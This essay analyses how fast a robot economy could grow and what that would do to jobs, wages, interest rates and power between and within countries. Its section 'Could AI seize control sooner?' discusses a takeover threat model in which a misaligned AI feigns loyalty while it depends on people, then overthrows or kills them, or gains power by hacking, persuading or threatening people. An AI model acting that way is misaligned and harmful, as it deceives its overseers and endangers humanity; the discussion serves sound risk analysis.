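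One reason is that most of the buildings and equipment are in use. The planner can't convert a dairy or a hospital without lowering living standards, which the model does not allow. The other reason is that much of the rest is housing, which a steelmaker couldn't use even if it were empty. People can put off buying durable goods such as cars, but these make up less than 2% of consumption, and letting people postpone buying them made almost no difference.

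This is consistent with Todd's estimate that the world's car plants could make about a billion robots a year, because robots are only a small part of what a fast-growing economy has to build. In Binder's model with round-the-clock shifts, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. At $30,000 each, 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, or a little over 1% of the value of existing buildings and equipment.

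If each robot did the work of four people, about 41 million robots could replace the entire US workforce. Even at the lower estimate of 80 million a year, the world's car plants could make that many in six months. But the robots would also need electricity and equipment. A robot draws about 1 kW, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. A billion of them working day and night would use about twice as much electricity as the United States now generates, not counting the data centres that control them or the furnaces and machine tools they operate.

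Converted car plants could still be important at the start, because Binder's model leaves out shortages of robot parts. Binder checked the robot numbers against the scenario in which Denain and Rivière think 5 to 15 million humanoids a year could be produced by 2030. The check roughly holds, although it compares a stock with annual production. In an economy growing at 0.71 per year, the robots in use equal about 1.4 years of production at the current rate, so a stock of 20 million implies output of around 14 million a year. This is near the top of the range, where reducer makers would have to expand very quickly. Converting car plants and their suppliers may therefore be necessary to stay on Binder's schedule, even if it can't do much to shorten it.

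### Who would buy so much output?

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* wondered why limits on what people want don't rule out such growth, and asked who would be buying a car every other day if the economy kept doubling every month.

For the first few doublings, the extra output would mostly be power stations, machine tools and mines, bought by investors rather than consumers. Binder expects these investors to compete with everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first and idle factories would reopen. More people might work in factories during the boom.

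Consumers could also buy a large part of the output without stopping growth. Once the economy has the right mix of industries, it could double every 20 months while saving only half of its output, and consumption would double just as often. During the transition, people could start to consume more after the first year. In one version of the model, utilities would then take 3.2 years to double instead of 2.4. The savings rate in such cases is typically 40% to 50% for the first few years. If people kept consuming 80% of output, utilities would still double in just under six years, assuming no construction lags.

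Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. If half of output were saved and the lag were half a year, even the United States would need about nine years to grow tenfold.

The objection is stronger over longer periods. Another reader replied that factories on an alien planet could keep multiplying whether or not the local animals wanted their products. The first reader answered that the comparison is poor if people stay in control, since they would have no reason to build factories whose output nobody wanted. Others suggested that arms races or vast ideological projects could give people a reason to keep building. Those are possible, but the first reader was right that they are special cases, because people in control would pursue growth for its own sake only if someone wanted it.

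People might also be unable to afford the output. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Machines take over both jobs, leaving the workers with no income. The owners want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, so they leave most of the machines idle and output collapses.

Imas also gives an example in which workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. Automation then cuts the workers' share to 5%. Average spending out of each extra dollar falls from 62 cents to 23.5 cents, and output falls by almost half, even though factories could make more than before.

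But this example leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, owners would have to invest more than half of output to prevent a slump, which Imas considers unrealistic unless they have many more profitable projects. Machines that can build more machines would provide such projects. In Binder's model, owners invest about half of output, and this investment makes the economy grow. In these models, high savings lead to a slump or a boom depending on whether owners expect new factories to be profitable.

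Investors might change their minds partway through a robot boom. The economist Caballero models an AI boom that investors' optimism helps to finance. In his model, the economy settles at a permanently higher level of capital if investors install enough of it before they correct their beliefs. Otherwise the transition fails, even though the technology is real. A robot boom would be vulnerable to this because most factories built in its early years would make equipment for factories that nobody had ordered yet.

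Falling wages could weaken demand before machines can do everything. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows why competition wouldn't prevent this. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings on wages, while its rivals bear most of the loss when those workers spend less. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes a similar spiral, in which weak demand lowers profits and leads more firms to replace workers with AI. But the basic version of *The AI Layoff Trap* assumes that owners buy none of the industry's output, so it can't show what would happen if they spent their profits on robots.

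Workers also help pay for automation through their savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of machines and AI save enough to pay for further automation on their own. Suppose output is 100, further automation costs 30 a year, and owners save half their income. If owners receive 40, they save 20, and workers must supply the other 10. If owners' income rises to 65, they save 32.5 and no longer need workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman show that breakaway can happen even if automation reduces total output, because automation moves income to people who save more of it. Before breakaway, automation that cuts wages too quickly can leave too little savings to fund further automation.

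Imas concludes that weak demand is likely to slow growth rather than reverse it. People keep finding new things to want, labour's share of income would probably fall gradually, and governments could give everyone a stake in the machines through a public investment fund like Alaska's oil fund. This conclusion seems right for a robot boom too. If weak demand discouraged investment and the savings rate fell from 50% to 30%, the first doubling would take a year longer.

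### Slow adoption and regulation

Firms often take years to use a new technology well. Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 show that American manufacturers tended to lose productivity when they first introduced industrial AI, partly because half-finished goods piled up while they adjusted. Established firms struggled more than young ones. Early adopters that got through this initial dip later grew faster on average.

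Slow adoption also matters because most past growth came from using machines for new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed. Binder's timetable starts only when robots can do all industrial work, so any delay in reaching that point adds to the four years.

Binder replies that slow adoption would delay rapid growth but not prevent it, and that a delay of a few years matters little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Generative AI has so far spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* similarly says that the roadblocks people expected haven't appeared. But most of that evidence comes from software, which a firm can start using in an afternoon. A better reply is that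 rapid growth doesn't require most firms to adopt robots. In the simple model of an automated sector, a few investors spending 0.1% of GDP could double total output in about twelve years.

Governments could also slow the transition deliberately. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* mentions limits on training large AI models and bans on using uncertified AI for certain tasks. Binder expects regulation to delay robots but doubts that it could stop them everywhere, because factories could move to places that allow them and those places would become much richer. Moorhouse goes further and summarises Binder's result as roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". That is hard to reconcile with the transition model, which includes regulation only through construction lags. In that model, a one-year lag is enough to delay the first doubling to nearly six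 years.

The effect of a rule would depend on which part of the process it slowed. A two-year wait for permits would delay the first factories by two years, but it need not reduce growth after that, because owners could apply well in advance and would have no steel or machines tied up while they waited. Rules that kept most investors out would also mainly cause a delay. Rules that slowed construction would reduce growth for as long as they were in force. If the average construction lag rose from half a year to two years for everything the economy builds, Binder's formula would give a maximum growth rate of 0.37 per year instead of 0.59, or annual growth of 45% instead of 80%.

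## Which annual growth rates would count as highly disruptive?

No agreed rate separates fast growth from highly disruptive growth. For the world economy, researchers usually set the threshold at 20% to 30% a year, which is about ten times the present rate and faster than any large economy has sustained. For robots, even 300% a year does little harm while factories make only tens of thousands of them. Growth of about 100% a year would probably be highly disruptive once robots had begun to displace a noticeable share of workers, because that displacement would then grow tenfold in just over three years.

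### The usual thresholds

The lowest threshold in common use comes from Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when AI might transform the world. According to Davidson, Cotra counted AI as transformative if it raised the growth of world output to 20–30% a year, and put the chance of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30%, the top of that range. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in 23 years, but at 30% it would become about 400 times as large in that time.

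Erdil and Besiroglu also use 30%, but they measure it from the highest output in any earlier year, so world output has to exceed 130% of its previous peak. Suppose a disaster cuts output from 100 to 60, and output recovers to 90 the next year. That is growth of 50%, but it doesn't count as explosive because output is still below its earlier peak. When growth is steady, the two definitions agree.

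These thresholds mark growth that departs from past rates, but none comes from a study of how much change workers, firms or governments can cope with. They can also miss a boom in physical production, because 40% annual growth in manufacturing, mining and construction might raise GDP by only about 11.5%.

### The fastest growth on record

The United States came close to Cotra's lower limit during the Second World War. Real GDP grew by 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Output nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944, growing by an average of about 14% a year. The country had millions of unemployed people to draw on after the Depression, and the government rationed consumer goods and stopped civilian car production.

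The East Asian booms were slower but lasted much longer. China's economy grew by an average of close to 10% a year for three decades after 1978, according to official figures, with peaks of around 15%. Japan and South Korea grew almost as fast in their best decades. China's boom moved hundreds of millions of people from farms to cities, so growth of 10% can transform a society if it continues for long enough.

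The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that some economists doubt a developed economy could sustain even double-digit growth, because none has done so. That record is better evidence that such growth would be new than that it can't happen, because all of these economies depended on human workers.

### Proposals to limit robot growth

Nobody seems to have used evidence about how fast people can adjust to work out what growth rate for robots would be disruptive. The closest thing is a limit in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

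Kokotajlo explained the limit in an interview from the same month, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the scenario, growth becomes so fast that governments worry about its "destabilising effects" and limit growth to about one doubling a year. They issue a limited number of tradable permits for robots and computing, and give the proceeds to citizens. Even with this limit, GDP grows by around 85% a year by 2032–33. Kokotajlo added that the limit is not one of the plan's core principles.

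A critique on LessWrong, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes a different figure from the scenario, in which governments cap the production of robots and computing at fourfold growth a year, or 300%. The two figures may describe different quantities, since robot production can quadruple while total output only doubles. In the scenario, the US cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, and a permit costs about $200,000.

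A limit of fourfold growth a year might not restrict anyone for several years. Humanoid production grew about that fast between 2022 and 2025. If it kept quadrupling every year from its rate in the third quarter of 2026, the world would be making 80 million humanoids a year by about the end of 2031, but Denain and Rivière expect growth to slow well before then.

According to the critique, the permit price is too low, and the arithmetic supports this. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot working around the clock could replace labour worth about $260,000 a year. At today's wages, the robot and its permit would together pay for themselves within 11 months, so buyers could afford to bid more.

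The critique also predicts disputes over what counts as a robot, and a split in US politics between Democrats who want strict caps to protect jobs and Republicans who want loose ones to create wealth. A cap in 2032 might also come too late, because the critique's median forecast for a large employment shock, if governments do nothing, is 2031.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a military reason for restricting growth: within a decade, a country growing at 150% a year would become about nine times as large as a rival growing at 100%. That is a reason for countries to grow at similar rates, but it doesn't show what rate their citizens could tolerate.

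### Why a percentage alone misleads

The table starts from the 16,000 humanoids that factories made in 2025 and shows what different growth rates would mean.

| Annual growth | Increase in the first year | Years to reach 1 million a year | Years to reach 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4,800 | 16 | 33 |
| 100% | 16,000 | 6 | 13 |
| 300% | 48,000 | 3 | 6 |

Annual growth of 30% would be explosive for the world economy but disappointingly slow for humanoid production. Current humanoids also do less work than people. MERICS reports that China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total by its count, and that those in Chinese factories are only about half as efficient as people. If all the humanoids made worldwide that year had worked one factory shift a day, they would have done the work of about 7,000 people.

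A modest growth rate can be far more disruptive than a high one if there are already many robots. Suppose each robot could do the work of four people, as Binder assumes for future machines. If the United States had 50,000 of them and the number grew by 300% in a year, the new robots could do the work of 600,000 people, or 0.4% of the US workforce of 165 million. If the country had 40 million and the number grew by only 30%, the new robots could do the work of 48 million people, or 29% of the workforce.

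### Combining rate, scale and time to adjust

A better test would combine the growth rate with the share of workers whom robots displace each year and the time those workers need to find other jobs. No study has established such a test, so the levels below are a proposal based on simple arithmetic:

extra unemployment = share of workers displaced each year × average years out of work

If robots displace 0.25% of workers a year and each person needs two years to find a new job, unemployment rises by half a percentage point. If they displace 2.5% a year, it rises by 5 points, about as much as in the US recession of 2007–09. It seems reasonable to call a rise of that size highly disruptive. In the United States, 2.5% of workers is about 4 million people. One million new robots a year could displace that many if each replaced four people.

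The growth rate determines how much warning people get. Displacement has to increase tenfold to go from the first level to the second:

| Annual growth in displacement | Time from half a point to 5 points of extra unemployment |
|---|---|
| 30% | 8.8 years |
| 100% | 3.3 years |
| 300% | 1.7 years |

While displacement is still rising, unemployment lags behind the formula by roughly a year, but this doesn't change the time between the two levels.

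With almost nine years of warning, governments could expand unemployment insurance and change what colleges teach. Three years is shorter than a US presidential term and many apprenticeships. With 20 months, a government could do little more than send people money. Growth of around 100% a year is therefore a sensible threshold for calling robot growth highly disruptive, provided robots are already displacing a few tenths of a per cent of workers each year. Growth of 30% could eventually cause just as much unemployment, but people would have far longer to respond.

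The exact levels matter relatively little. If half of the robots' work went into extra output and displaced nobody, it would take twice as many robots to cause the same unemployment. At 100% annual growth, that would delay the shock by only a year. The assumption that people find new jobs within two years matters more, since robots might take those jobs too.

### What past shocks did to jobs

Most research on robots and jobs concerns industrial arms, which can do only a narrow range of tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Nationwide, that increase would be about 165,000 robots, roughly half of what J.P. Morgan expects US humanoid factories to make in 2030.

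Extrapolating from this to millions of humanoids would be risky. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots replaced. A robot that could also cook, clean and stack shelves would leave displaced factory workers with fewer such jobs to move into.

Competition from Chinese imports shows how much harm a small national shock can do. Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that it eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is about 0.1% of the workforce a year, less than half the lower level in the test above. But the losses were concentrated in places that depended on a few industries. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that employment in the worst-hit areas had still not recovered by 2019. If robots first replaced people in a few industrial regions, those regions could suffer badly long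 before national unemployment rose by 5 points.

Employment can also change greatly without explosive growth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey of economists and AI experts on what would happen if AI advanced extremely rapidly by 2030. They predicted US growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, about 10 million fewer jobs, and 80% of wealth held by the richest tenth. Spread evenly until 2050, the job losses would be about 0.25% of the workforce a year.

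*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030, with AI taking over mental work and displaced workers searching for jobs in other occupations. In its mildest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a percentage point. Workers can find new jobs fairly easily when displacement is that slow and most manual jobs remain. Neither condition would hold if the number of robots increased rapidly.

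### Would wages fall?

Economic theory doesn't settle whether full automation would raise or lower wages. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their previous level once investors have provided the machines and buildings that the larger workforce needs.

The growth rate matters because wages are lower until other capital catches up with the larger workforce. In the standard growth model, doubling the workforce without adding other capital reduces wages by about 21%. Investors might be able to build factories and power stations fast enough if the robot workforce grew by 30% a year, but at 300% the supply would probably fall behind.

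Robots might instead be much better at some jobs than others. Wages could then fall in the jobs robots did best, but Trammell and Korinek show that people's total earnings would rise, because cheap robot work would make the remaining human work more valuable.

Trammell and Korinek also describe a case in which better robots permanently reduce wages, because investors buy more robots that work without people and less equipment that people use. If equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, doubling the productivity of robots reduces wages by 29%. With the same share, if robots improve by 10% a year, people's productivity has to grow by more than 5% a year for wages to rise. In rich countries it has grown by about 2% a year.

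Limited land would reduce wages by less. If land and other natural resources earn 5% of income and robots are perfect substitutes for people, a tenfold increase in both the combined workforce and its machines would reduce wages by about 11%, unless technology improves.

Even if wages stayed the same, workers would receive a much smaller share of income. If they now receive two-thirds, and output grew tenfold while total wages didn't change, their share would fall to less than 7%. If output doubled every year, that would take just over three years. Workers could buy as much as before, but anything in limited supply, such as a house in a good location, might become unaffordable as other people grew richer.

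### Dearer goods and higher interest rates

People might notice higher prices before they saw any benefit from cheap robots. The early shortage of machinery that Binder expects could be severe, because machinery makes up only about 1% of US output. If investors tried to spend 5% of GDP a year on machinery for robot factories, they would need more than four times as much machinery as American firms make.

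Households buy little machinery, but they would still pay more for cars if carmakers converted their plants to make robots, and they would compete with robot factories for builders and electricity. During the Second World War, the US government used rationing and price controls to deal with similar shortages. In a private boom, prices would rise until supply caught up, unless governments intervened.

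Interest rates could rise too. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines can reproduce themselves, the interest rate has to equal the return on building more of them. Nobody would lend at 5% if they could safely earn 30% by investing in robots.

Interest rates that high would hurt many people who had nothing to do with robots. A bond that pays $1,000 in ten years is worth $614 today at an interest rate of 5%, but only $73 at 30%. Pension funds and banks that held such bonds would suffer huge losses. Annual interest on a $300,000 variable-rate mortgage would rise from $15,000 to $90,000.

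These losses could come years before most of the extra output, because the automated sector would start out small. However, interest rates might not rise as high as the return on robots, because expensive machinery would reduce early profits and many savers would doubt that the boom would last. No rich country has had inflation-adjusted interest rates near 30% for years on end, so economists have to rely almost entirely on theory.

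### Could societies absorb the change?

Fast growth would produce more than enough to compensate the people it displaced. Suppose output grew by 30% in a year and robots displaced 5% of workers. If those workers had average pay and wages were two-thirds of GDP, their lost income would equal about 3.3% of GDP. Replacing all of it would take a ninth of that year's growth.

Governments might struggle to raise the money for compensation in time, though. In the early years, much of the extra output would be machine tools and power stations, which people can't consume. Governments would have to tax or borrow from people who would otherwise have bought consumer goods or invested in the boom.

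In *AI 2040*, robot permit sales help pay for a "citizens' dividend". If the US government sold 80 million permits at $200,000 each in one year, it would raise $16 trillion. That is about enough to pay every American $45,000, the dividend that the LessWrong critique gives for 2032. Astral Codex Ten gives a lower starting figure of $25,000 in 2033. By 2036–37, Americans live comfortably, though only 8% have paid jobs. But Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the period would be "very bewildering and scary".

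Workers might gain at first from the extra factory hiring that Binder expects. Very fast growth doesn't in itself destroy jobs. US unemployment fell from about 15% in 1940 to just over 1% in 1944, as hiring rose during the Second World War. But wartime factories needed people for nearly every task, and the armed forces took millions more, whereas a robot boom would need people only for tasks that robots could not yet do.

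An early hiring boom could also make the later shock worse. People who moved into factories would be in the jobs that robots were most likely to take next. Low unemployment would give governments little reason to prepare, and if robot production was doubling every year, they might have only a few years before the jobs began to disappear.

Slowing growth would give people more time but delay the benefits. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". A limit of one doubling a year would cause a shorter delay than one might think. If output could otherwise quadruple every year, the limit would delay a tenfold increase by about 20 months. A limit of 30% a year would delay it by about seven years.

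## How could fast robot growth shift power between and within countries?

A country that slowed robot growth to protect its workers might fall behind countries that did not. If output doubles every year, a two-year lead gives a country four times its rival's industrial capacity, and it could use that capacity to make weapons. Whether it could then dominate the rival depends on nuclear weapons, imported parts and how easily others could copy its machines. Automation could also shift power within countries, because governments would depend less on people's taxes and military service. Most detailed proposals for international agreements on AI would limit computing but not robots or factories.

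### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capacity

If two countries follow the same steady growth path and one of them starts earlier, its output is larger by a factor of

2^(lead / doubling time)

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Value of a six-month lead | Value of a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.01 times | 1.06 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1.14 times | 1.69 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1.41 times | 4 times |
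| 300% | 6 months | 2 times | 16 times |

A two-year lead therefore puts an economy 6% ahead at today's growth rate and 69% ahead at the usual threshold for explosive growth. Binder uses the fourfold figure for an economy that doubles every year. At first the lead would be much smaller, about 38%, because today's economy would take about 4.3 years to double for the first time.

If both countries grow at the same rate, the follower stays two years behind and a quarter of the leader's size. The relative gap widens only if the leader grows faster.

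One way to do that is to save more. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.80 per year if they reinvested everything. One reinvests everything, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.40. After two years their outputs have grown by factors of e^1.6 = 5.0 and e^0.8 = 2.2, so the first country produces a little over twice as much as the second.

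Fast robot growth might favour governments that can hold down consumption to save more of their output. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial race. But in Binder's transition model, saving more than about half of output helps little at first, because a shortage of machinery limits growth.

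A lead also widens if growth keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's initial output and k is the same for everyone. A country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose that the leader starts with an output of 100 and initial growth of 10% a year, and the follower with 50 and 5%. The leader is twice as large at the start, three times as large after five years and 11 times as large after nine. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year ten, so it can describe only part of the path.

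Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, would bring the share to 73%.

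### Who starts ahead?

China leads in robot hardware. It accounted for almost 60% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025, and IDC put its share of the humanoid market at 95% in the first half of 2026. If the rest of the world makes one humanoid for every 19 made in China, it needs 4.2 doublings to reach China's current output. At the recent doubling time of six months, that would take about two years.

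China also depends less on foreign robot makers than it used to. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that China makes 57% of its industrial robots at home, whereas a decade ago imports met nearly three-quarters of its demand. Its share of world exports of industrial robots rose from 5.9% in 2020 to 16.7% in 2024. The United States has none of the ten largest industrial robot companies and imports most of its robots from Japan and Germany. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite an estimate that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

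These figures show who makes and buys today's machines, most of which do narrow, repetitive jobs. A robot economy would also need AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies, and the United States has had a small lead in that area. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped developing AI, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even if the number of robots doubled every year, a six-month lead would give a country only 41% more robots, and a rival with more factories could easily outweigh that.

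Neither country could expand alone without a severe loss. Chinese robot makers import special ball screws from Germany and Japan and computer modules from Nvidia, while the rest of the world needs Chinese magnets. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. It argues that a leading country might accept this because rapid growth would soon make up the loss. Recovery would take 1.6 doublings of output, which is 19 months if output doubles every year but nearly seven years at the pace of the first doubling in Binder's transition model. Recovery would therefore be slowest in the years when a leading country had most reason to fear that others would catch up.

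A government might still restrict trade for military reasons. *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) models two countries that trade now but may fight later. It examines when trade shifts the future balance of power so much that one country prefers not to trade, even though trading would make it richer today.

Imitation is a bigger obstacle to dominance. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting technology developed elsewhere. A rival could buy a robot, take it apart and copy it. Forethought also points out that most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies could earn a lot by directing workers in German factories, for example, but the robots those factories built would be in Germany. Forethought thinks a leader probably could outgrow the rest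 of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected secrets to leak much less once AI had replaced the people who knew them. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of months or years in AI and nobody attacked it or imposed a strict embargo. Replacing people with AI might protect designs and software, but it would not stop a rival from examining robots already on sale.

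### From factories to armed forces

Binder argues that a country with a fully automated economy could make more weapons of every type than its rivals. Its arms factories would run without workers and its army would need fewer and fewer soldiers, so a state with few people could have more firepower than a much more populous one. Davidson and Hadshar likewise think that a fast industrial explosion could quickly give the leading nation a decisive economic and military advantage.

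Countries fight with the weapons they already have, so a lead in production takes time to become a comparable lead in military strength. Suppose two countries each own 1,000 missiles, and the leader makes 400 a year while its rival makes 100. After a year the leader has 1,400 and the rival 1,100, so the leader has only 27% more. If both double their production every year, the leader has 3,800 after three years and the rival 1,700, so a fourfold lead in production has led to a little more than a twofold lead in missiles.

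Factories also take time to switch to weapons. General Motors' Eastern Aircraft Division reached 215 Avenger torpedo bombers a month 21 months after the Navy's letter of intent. General-purpose robots might retrain in hours, but explosives and guidance systems would need their own plants, and crews would have to test new weapons before commanders could rely on them. A leader that stopped to make weapons would also give up some growth, so it might prefer to wait and arm later with a larger industry.

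One suggestion in Davidson and MacAskill's discussion is that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. Countries have recently taken roughly 30 years to double their output. But past doublings came with better technology, whereas Binder's economy grows by making more of the same machines. Having twice as many of today's drones would help in a war, but it would not give a country the drones of 30 years from now. The leading country would gain that technological advantage only if AI also sped up weapons research.

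Nuclear weapons make industrial size matter even less. A state that can destroy its enemy's main cities after suffering an attack doesn't need to match the enemy's industrial output. For decades China had a few hundred warheads while the United States had thousands, and neither side could assume that a war would stay limited.

Mass production could eventually weaken nuclear deterrence. The leading country might build enough drones and sensors to track mobile launchers and submarines, and enough interceptors to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. If stopping one warhead takes interceptors costing four times as much as the missile that carries it, a country could not keep up with an equal rival's missiles, but it could if it had 16 times the rival's production. The defence would have to work almost perfectly the first time, though, and the rival could respond with decoys or other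 ways to deliver a bomb. A large production lead therefore makes conventional dominance plausible much sooner than safety from nuclear retaliation.

### Would a trailing state strike first?

A state that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the rising state could offer concessions to avoid a war but can't credibly promise to honour them once it is strong enough to take them back.

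A simple example shows why the speed of the shift matters. Suppose that two equally strong states dispute something worth 100 a year for the next ten years, and that a war would cost each of them 100. If the trailing state fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything:

0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400

If the trailing state waits a year, the leader can give it the full 100 for that year. After that, it can count only on what it could gain by fighting later, which is its new chance of winning times 900, minus 100. Suppose its chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined output, and its own economy grows by 3% a year.

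| Leader's annual growth | Trailing state's chance of winning after a year | Value of waiting | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 435 | 400 |
| 30% | 44% | 398 | 400 |
| 100% | 34% | 306 | 400 |

These numbers are invented, so 30% is not a real threshold for war. But faster growth by the leader always makes waiting less attractive to the trailing state, and a higher cost of war makes it more attractive. If a nuclear exchange raised the cost to 500, fighting now would be worth nothing, and the trailing state would wait even if the leader's output doubled every year. Nuclear weapons can therefore deter an early attack by the weaker side as well as a later one by the stronger side.

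The historical record is mixed. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's army would be too strong for them within a few years, and historians still dispute how much this contributed to the First World War. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, but did not do so. Some research on power shifts has found that the rising state is more likely to start the war, to complete its rise sooner.

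Sabotage and cyberattacks would be cheaper than war and so more tempting. A young robot industry would be an easy target, because it might depend on one or two gear suppliers and a few large assembly plants. Once thousands of factories in many regions could replace one another's output, an attack would achieve much less. The risk of such an attack may therefore be highest early in the boom, before the leading country's advantage is clear in its national output.

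### Rulers who need fewer people

Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Binder argues that this dependence has helped make rulers accountable, and that full automation could make every state like a "petrostate", whose rulers get their income from oil and can ignore their people.

Fast growth could end governments' dependence on workers' taxes within a single term of office. If output doubled every year while total wages stayed the same, workers' share of income would fall from two-thirds to less than 7% in just over three years. With a flat income tax, their share of tax payments would fall just as far.

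The comparison with oil states has weaknesses. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one, while many oil-rich autocracies were autocratic before they had any oil. Political scientists therefore disagree about how much oil itself harms democracy. Also, a government can easily take control of a few oilfields, whereas thousands of firms and millions of shareholders might own a robot economy. These owners would have money and a strong interest in limiting the government's power, though they might not protect people who owned nothing.

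Replacing soldiers and officials with machines could matter more than replacing taxpayers. Coups and crackdowns have often failed because troops refused orders. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson argues that advanced AI would make power grabs by tiny groups possible, mainly because they would no longer need other people's help. Industrialisation had the opposite effect, because countries needed educated citizens to use the new technology and stay competitive.

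Military technology may also have helped democracy spread. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* recounts the common explanation that democracies expanded when they had the best weapons and ways of fighting of their time. If mass armies of riflemen gave ordinary people political influence, robot armies could take it away. But ancient democracies are weak evidence for how modern ones would respond, because only about 10–20% of Athens' residents were citizens.

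The computer scientist David Duvenaud told Wilbin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet largely missed out on the new wealth. Kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads. This suggests that today's rulers might not control a robot economy either, but voters could lose their influence in the same way. The interview also covers the argument that democracy might be "a brief historical blip" if AI can do all human work.

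The British example is less reassuring for a robot boom because Britain took almost a century, from 1832 to 1928, to extend the vote from a small minority of men to all adults. During that time, people organised unions and parties, and employers and armies still needed workers and soldiers. In a robot boom, people would have to secure new protections within a few years, while robots were making strikes and refusals to fight less effective.

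### Could AI seize control sooner?

Davidson and Hadshar argue that faster physical growth would, other things being equal, allow AI to overthrow humanity sooner. An AI with goals that conflict with people's would have a reason to wait while it still depended on them to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. Robots that could do all this would remove that reason. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed fictional example. In one of its two endings, people let AI build a vast robot economy because it appears loyal, and the AI kills them once it no longer needs them.

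The growth rate determines how long AI would keep depending on people. If AI needed a thousandfold increase in the number of capable robots before it could do without people, that would take ten doublings. This is 20 years if robots double every two years, ten if they double every year and five if they double every six months. With faster growth, people would have less time to notice dangerous behaviour, and the AI might control more of the economy before they did.

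However, an AI may not need a very large robot economy to become self-sufficient. The factories, mines and power stations needed to maintain it could amount to far less than the world's present industry. It might also gain power without robots, by hacking computer systems or by paying, persuading or threatening people. Slowing robot production would delay routes to power that depend on new infrastructure, but would do little to prevent the others.

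### Could countries agree to grow more slowly?

Binder thinks competition would make any restraint on using robots unstable, because factories would move to wherever robots were allowed. If the United States refused to use robots and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to keep every other country from building or importing robots.

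The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is based on a more hopeful view of history. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists precedents for most of the treaty's provisions. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear plants with cameras and sensors, and the START I treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to share data from missile tests. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more could have built them.

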